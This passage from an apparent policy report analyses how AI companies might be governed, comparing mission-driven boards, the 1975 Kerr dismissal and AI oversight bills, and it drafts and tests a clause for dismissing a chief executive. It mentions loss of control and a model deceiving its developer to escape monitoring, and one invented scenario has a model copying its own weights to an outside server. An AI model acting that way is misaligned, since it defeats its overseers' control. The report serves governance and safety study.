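In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. Israeli law did not let Zinger exclude the settlements while selling in the rest of the country, so the decision probably meant leaving Israel altogether. At least half a dozen US states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. Unilever's market value fell by almost 10 billion dollars in a short time, although it had also just published disappointing results.

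Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever ended the case by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, including in the settlements, where the directors had tried to stop sales. The directors sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company in December 2025, and the new owner imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

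Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. The facts are mostly on the public record, but they support more than one conclusion. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, blames the other side and treats Ben & Jerry's as an example of what happens when nothing restrains a parent company whose aims differ from its subsidiary's.

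Both readings are plausible because the directors had enough power to start a dispute but not to win it. They could not dismiss the chief executive, who answered to Unilever. The chief executive also added a promise to stay in Israel to their announcement, against their wishes. Unilever could then hand the Israeli business to Zinger over their objections. The case is good evidence that self-appointed directors can misjudge their own strength, but weaker evidence about a body that can replace a company's leader.

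OpenAI is Fried and Reiter's other example. Fried told Gioino that the directors who dismissed Altman had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", because Altman stayed and researchers who were more worried about safety left. He is right that the directors failed, but it is harder to show that they made OpenAI less safe. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows how Altman would have run the company if the directors had not challenged him.

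Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combine investors with mission directors in this way. Two of them have had a public crisis, which is a reason for caution, but three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Whether insulation is the purpose

Defenders of these bodies can reply that they are useful because they are insulated from investors. Directors whom investors can remove for giving up profits will rarely do so. Investors can also know the terms before they invest. Before 2025, OpenAI told all investors in its for-profit company that they might lose their money and should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

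Fried and Reiter accept part of this reply. They do not count harm to investors as a failure if it advances the mission, and they say they do not know whether insulated directors at OpenAI are good for society. They object that the same insulation protects directors who are damaging the mission. Judges have similar protection, but they must normally give reasons, and higher courts can overturn their decisions. Trustees who replace a company's directors have no similar duty to explain themselves.

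Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy is Anthropic's "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of shareholders end the trust. They expect it to restrain the trustees without anyone having to use it. They think investors would probably leave the trustees alone in a real emergency, partly for fear of public criticism, but would be more willing to act if the trustees' behaviour looked plainly unreasonable.

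Fried and Reiter made this argument in May 2026, before Anthropic published the terms of the trust. The 85 per cent threshold makes the switch a weaker check than they expected, so their objection applies more strongly to Anthropic. The threshold also leaves the trustees freer to put the mission ahead of profit.

Even if the kill switch were easier to use, it would let investors protect themselves from the trustees but give people outside the company no similar protection from trustees who do too little. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue the foundation's directors on the public's behalf. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the motivation, means or political influence to do this effectively.

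### Whether Kerr answered to anyone

Kerr fits Fried's description only in part. He did not appoint himself or choose his successor. Whitlam had selected him and could ask the Queen to recall him, whereas no investor could remove OpenAI's directors in 2023. But this check stopped working as soon as Kerr dismissed Whitlam, because the power to request a recall passed to Fraser, who owed his new office to Kerr.

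The possibility of recall also made Kerr behave worse before the dismissal, because fear of it was one of his main reasons for not warning Whitlam. A person with the power to dismiss a leader can be too accountable to that leader, as well as too independent of everyone else.

Kerr's best answer to Fried's criticism is that he gave up control of the outcome almost at once. He could dismiss a prime minister but could not govern in the prime minister's place, and voters chose a government 32 days later. Mission directors decide every year how much profit to give up, and no outside vote settles whether they were right. Pakistan's presidents resembled mission directors more than Kerr did, because they could judge for themselves when to dismiss a government and could then dismiss the next one.

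Under Fried and Reiter's test, directors fail if they harm the people they override and also defeat their own purpose. Kerr harmed Whitlam's government, but he said he wanted the budget passed and the voters to decide, and he got both. He was less successful in his other aim of keeping the Queen out of Australian politics, since Australians argued for decades about what the Palace had known.

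## A dismissal power for an AI company, drafted and tested

Politicians, companies and researchers published many plans for controlling AI developers in 2025 and 2026. Most would let someone stop a dangerous model but leave the chief executive in place, and a few would allow action against the chief executive through the board. None appears to draw on the 1975 dismissal or on reserve powers, although several raise the same problem Kerr had, which is how to protect the person who holds the power.

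### Plans to stop a model

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The Secretary would have to explain the finding in writing and state what would end the order. The order would bind the company and anyone who knowingly joined in the prohibited work, so a chief executive would have to obey it but would keep the job.

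Other plans differ mainly in who checks the models. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory outside audits and a government power to block dangerous models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) compared that power to grounding unsafe aircraft. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block releases, and companies could challenge a block in federal court, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

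Safety groups did not ask for power over executives either. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations sent Senate leaders their minimum demands: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to set further rules. House committees had approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. President Trump had endorsed a framework under which the companies regulate themselves, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*.

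### Plans that reach the chief executive

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would give a federal fund influence over chief executives through ownership. AI companies with annual receipts above $200 million would have to issue new shares to the fund until it held half of each class. Seven commissioners would vote those shares and put as many representatives on each board as the votes allowed. Half the votes is not a majority, so the commissioners would need support from others to dismiss anyone. On a plain reading of the bill, they would also receive half of the special shares through which OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust choose directors, and could probably stop either body from changing the board.

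Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a Michigan candidate's campaign plan, proposes that the public appoint or elect a bare majority of directors at every leading AI company. Those directors could dismiss even a founder who controls the shareholders' votes, unless the company's charter took that power away from the board, as SpaceX's does.

OpenAI has suggested that the US government might own 5 per cent of the company, but that stake would not let officials dismiss Sam Altman, because only the foundation appoints directors. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to restrict an OpenAI model. Governments sometimes hold a golden share, which gives them special rights, such as a veto, however little of the company they own. A golden share could include a right to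 dismiss the chief executive, but no published plan for an AI company appears to go that far.

An industry-run safety body could regulate some AI company employees individually. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. He compared it to Finra, which regulates American stockbrokers (Claims Journal, 2026). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that such a body could license the safety officers who sign off a company's evaluations, but does not suggest licensing chief executives. The licences that the campaign group ControlAI proposes are for developers and their models. No plan for AI companies appears to include a fitness test like the one that bank chief executives face in Britain.

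### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report, and nobody has adopted it. It would have to go in the company's certificate of incorporation, as would a rule letting shareholders remove officers.

1. **Holder.** A panel of five people holds this power. Each serves a single six-year term, and the terms are staggered. Members own no shares in the company or its rivals. A new member needs the approval of both the outside directors and the sitting members. Only a court may remove a member, for misconduct or incapacity.
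2. **Ground.** The panel may dismiss a chief executive who has knowingly hidden a critical safety incident from the board or the safety committee, or knowingly ordered a release that the committee or a public authority has halted.
3. **Warning.** Four members must first sign a warning that states the facts, what the chief executive must do to correct the breach, and a deadline 72 hours away. A chief executive who complies keeps the post, unless this is the second warning in two years.
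4. **Standstill.** From the warning until the process ends, nobody may change this clause, dismiss a witness or destroy records.
5. **Reasons.** If the chief executive does not comply, four members may dismiss him or her. The panel publishes its reasons that day, or earlier if the warning becomes public. It may withhold only details that would expose a confidential source or help someone misuse a model.
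6. **Caretaker.** A person whom the outside directors have already named, and who has agreed in writing to serve, takes over. The caretaker may not release a more capable model, sell major assets, dismiss senior staff or reinstate the chief executive.
7. **Review.** A retired judge, whom the panel and the outside directors chose in advance, decides within 14 days whether the panel had its ground and followed this procedure. If not, the chief executive returns at once.
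8. **Referral.** On the thirtieth day the outside directors vote to confirm the dismissal or reverse it, and publish their reasons. If they do not vote, the dismissal stands.

If the panel delivers a warning on the morning of 1 March, the deadline is the morning of 4 March. If the panel dismisses the chief executive that day, the judge must rule by 18 March and the directors vote on 3 April. The directors therefore know more than two weeks before they vote whether the dismissal was valid.

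### What each choice costs

The power goes to a private panel because a president could control a public official who held it. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The Sanders bill would protect its commissioners from removal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection might not survive a legal challenge. A president who can dismiss the official can also decide which chief executives are safe. Thomas looks for independence in a nonprofit board beyond the president's reach, and the choice of a private panel follows the same reasoning. The drawback is that voters can hold a government to account, whereas nobody outside the company and the panel chooses the panel's members. Fried and Reiter object to mission directors on the same ground, and giving the company's directors the final vote only partly answers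 them.

The ground uses the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events: someone obtaining or altering a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. These are easier to check than a pattern of evasive conversations. But the OpenAI directors' case in 2023 was mostly about such a pattern, so they would still have needed the board's ordinary power to dismiss without cause. Proving that someone acted "knowingly" will also be hard, as it is with the culpability test for bankers.

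Of the choices in the draft, the warning has the greatest drawback. Unlike Whitlam, the chief executive could not remove the holder first, but could still rally employees, investors and friendly officials against the panel. OpenAI's staff organised their letter in only three days in 2023, and a 72-hour deadline would give a popular chief executive the same amount of time before any dismissal.

A shorter deadline would reduce that danger but make the warning less fair. Game gave Lang 17 hours, which was enough to withdraw a circular. A chief executive may need longer to establish what a model did across several computer systems, and the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report an incident to the government. To limit a campaign, the clause lets the panel publish its reasons as soon as the warning becomes public, so that employees would have both accounts before they signed anything.

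The standstill would not stop a founder who controls the votes from replacing the outside directors before they voted on the dismissal. This would be harder where a separate class of shares elects the outside directors, as at Anthropic.

Naming a caretaker who has already agreed to serve should avoid the trouble that OpenAI's board had with its interim chief executives. But a chief executive who knows who the caretaker is has a reason to sideline them. The limits on the caretaker also stop the company from releasing a better model for about a month, while its rivals can keep releasing theirs.

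A company's certificate cannot impose a deadline on a court, so the clause uses a retired judge. The judge would have less authority than a court, and either side might still sue. The referral's weakness is that the chief executive may have chosen some of the directors. They could restore him or her on the thirtieth day, but they would have to do it publicly, after a written finding of what the chief executive had done.

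### A hidden incident

In the first invented case, a model under test copies its own weights to an outside server. The chief executive tells staff to record the event as a network fault and says nothing to the board. An engineer takes the server logs to the panel, which warns the chief executive to give the directors a full account within three days.

If the chief executive complies, the panel's role ends. The directors have by then learned from the warning about both the incident and the attempt to hide it, and can still dismiss the chief executive themselves. A second attempt within two years could end in dismissal even if the chief executive corrected it.

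Suppose instead that the chief executive insists the copying was a planned exercise. The panel has one witness, some logs and three days. OpenAI's directors also relied heavily on one source, and never properly tested her evidence. If the panel dismisses the chief executive and the judge then finds that the exercise was genuine, the chief executive returns within 14 days in a stronger position than before. To test the claim, the panel would need investigators and a right to inspect records, which the clause does not give it.

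It would also need people to come forward. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting members of the public report incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, and by giving licensed outside assessors access to the records and staff of the largest developers. Evidence from an assessor would be much safer to act on than one engineer's account.

### A release that the safety committee has halted

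In the second case, a safety committee halts a model on a Friday, and the chief executive orders staff to publish its weights that evening. The ground for dismissal is easy to prove, because it depends on the times of two written orders. But the warning is useless, because by Monday other people will have copied the weights and nobody can recall them.

The clause therefore needs an exception. When a breach is under way and nobody could undo it later, all five members acting together should be able to suspend the chief executive at once, with the 72 hours running during the suspension. The caretaker could then cancel the release. US bank regulators have a similar power to suspend first and hold the hearing later. However, the exception would let the panel surprise the chief executive again, and the panel will be tempted to describe ordinary breaches as urgent. Requiring all five votes makes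 that harder, but it also lets one member who is absent or friendly to the chief executive prevent the suspension.

Even then, the five members might not meet in time. An engineer who refused to publish the weights, or a system that blocked publication without the committee's approval, would stop the release faster. A government order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as officials served it on the company. Here, a dismissal power is useful mainly afterwards, to stop the same person from doing it again.

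The chief executive might also have a good reason, for example if the halted release contains a fix for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. The clause has no exception for good motives, so the panel could dismiss a chief executive who was right. The outside directors could reverse the decision, but only on the thirtieth day.

### A captured panel

In the third case, a chief executive refuses to supply a model for a government programme. An official telephones two panel members and suggests that the company would have fewer problems under a different chief executive. A former executive who wants the job encourages them. The company reported a minor incident a day late, and the two members propose to call this concealment.

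The US government already has plenty of influence over AI companies. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for new models is voluntary only in name.

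Two members cannot issue a warning, so the plotters need two more. If they find two more members, the chief executive can point out that the company reported the incident, and that the ground for dismissal requires knowingly hiding it. If the panel dismisses the chief executive anyway, the former executive cannot take over, because the directors named the caretaker earlier, and an honest judge would reverse the decision within two weeks. These protections make a captured panel much less useful to the official.

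They do not help if the two members privately tell the chief executive that a warning is coming unless he or she resigns. A tired or frightened chief executive might agree, as Bob Diamond did at Barclays, and nobody would review the reasons. An official could also persuade the panel to protect a favoured chief executive by doing nothing, and the clause offers no remedy for that. The Sanders bill requires commissioners to publish how they vote and to step aside from some decisions about former employers. A similar duty on the panel to publish every contact with officials about a chief executive would help, but only if members obeyed it.

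### The case for having no such power

The power could destabilise a company even if the panel never used it. Investors, customers and employees would know that five people could remove the chief executive within three days, and anyone who wanted the job would have a reason to bring accusations to the panel. Opposition leaders in Pakistan similarly encouraged presidents to use their power. An AI company may also need its chief executive most during a safety incident, when a leadership contest would take up the time of the people trying to contain the incident.

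The argument about capture relies mainly on examples of governments that own shares. R Street, a free-market think tank, describes how France spent about 1.3 billion dollars in 2015 to raise its stake in the car maker Renault from 15 to almost 20 per cent. France wanted to defeat a proposal to keep one vote per share. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* adds that other directors might change their votes for fear of government retribution, and that government representatives who share the same goals and sit on rival companies' boards could weaken competition.

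Owning a stake in a company can also influence a government. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's holdings in oil companies made its government reluctant to act on climate change. These examples are strong evidence against giving the dismissal power to a government that is also an investor. They are weaker evidence against giving it to a panel whose members have no stake in the company and cannot run it, though officials could still put pressure on those members, as the captured panel shows.

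The most persuasive objection to a dismissal power is that powers over models are enough. The danger usually comes from a particular model, and halting it does not require finding a new chief executive or persuading the staff to accept one. OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release. The FRONTIER Act would extend government control to models that a company uses only internally, and its audits would make regulators less dependent on what the chief executive tells them. If Congress passed a similar law, much of the need for a dismissal power would disappear.

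Some need for a dismissal power would remain. Stokel-Walker distinguishes having a legal right to intervene from using it, and a committee that a chief executive has deceived may not know that it should intervene. The Act's fines, up to a million dollars a day for many breaches, would also be small for companies worth more than a trillion dollars. But the board can already dismiss a chief executive who deceives it, so a separate power matters only when the directors are unwilling or unable to act.

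Directors are least able to dismiss a chief executive where a founder controls the votes, as at Meta and SpaceX, and those founders have little reason to accept a clause like this one. Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI can already do this. Companies that adopted the clause voluntarily would mostly be those that need it less, and only a law could extend it to the others. That law would have to give the power to someone whom neither the founder nor the president could remove, and the American government may no longer be able to provide such a person from its own agencies.
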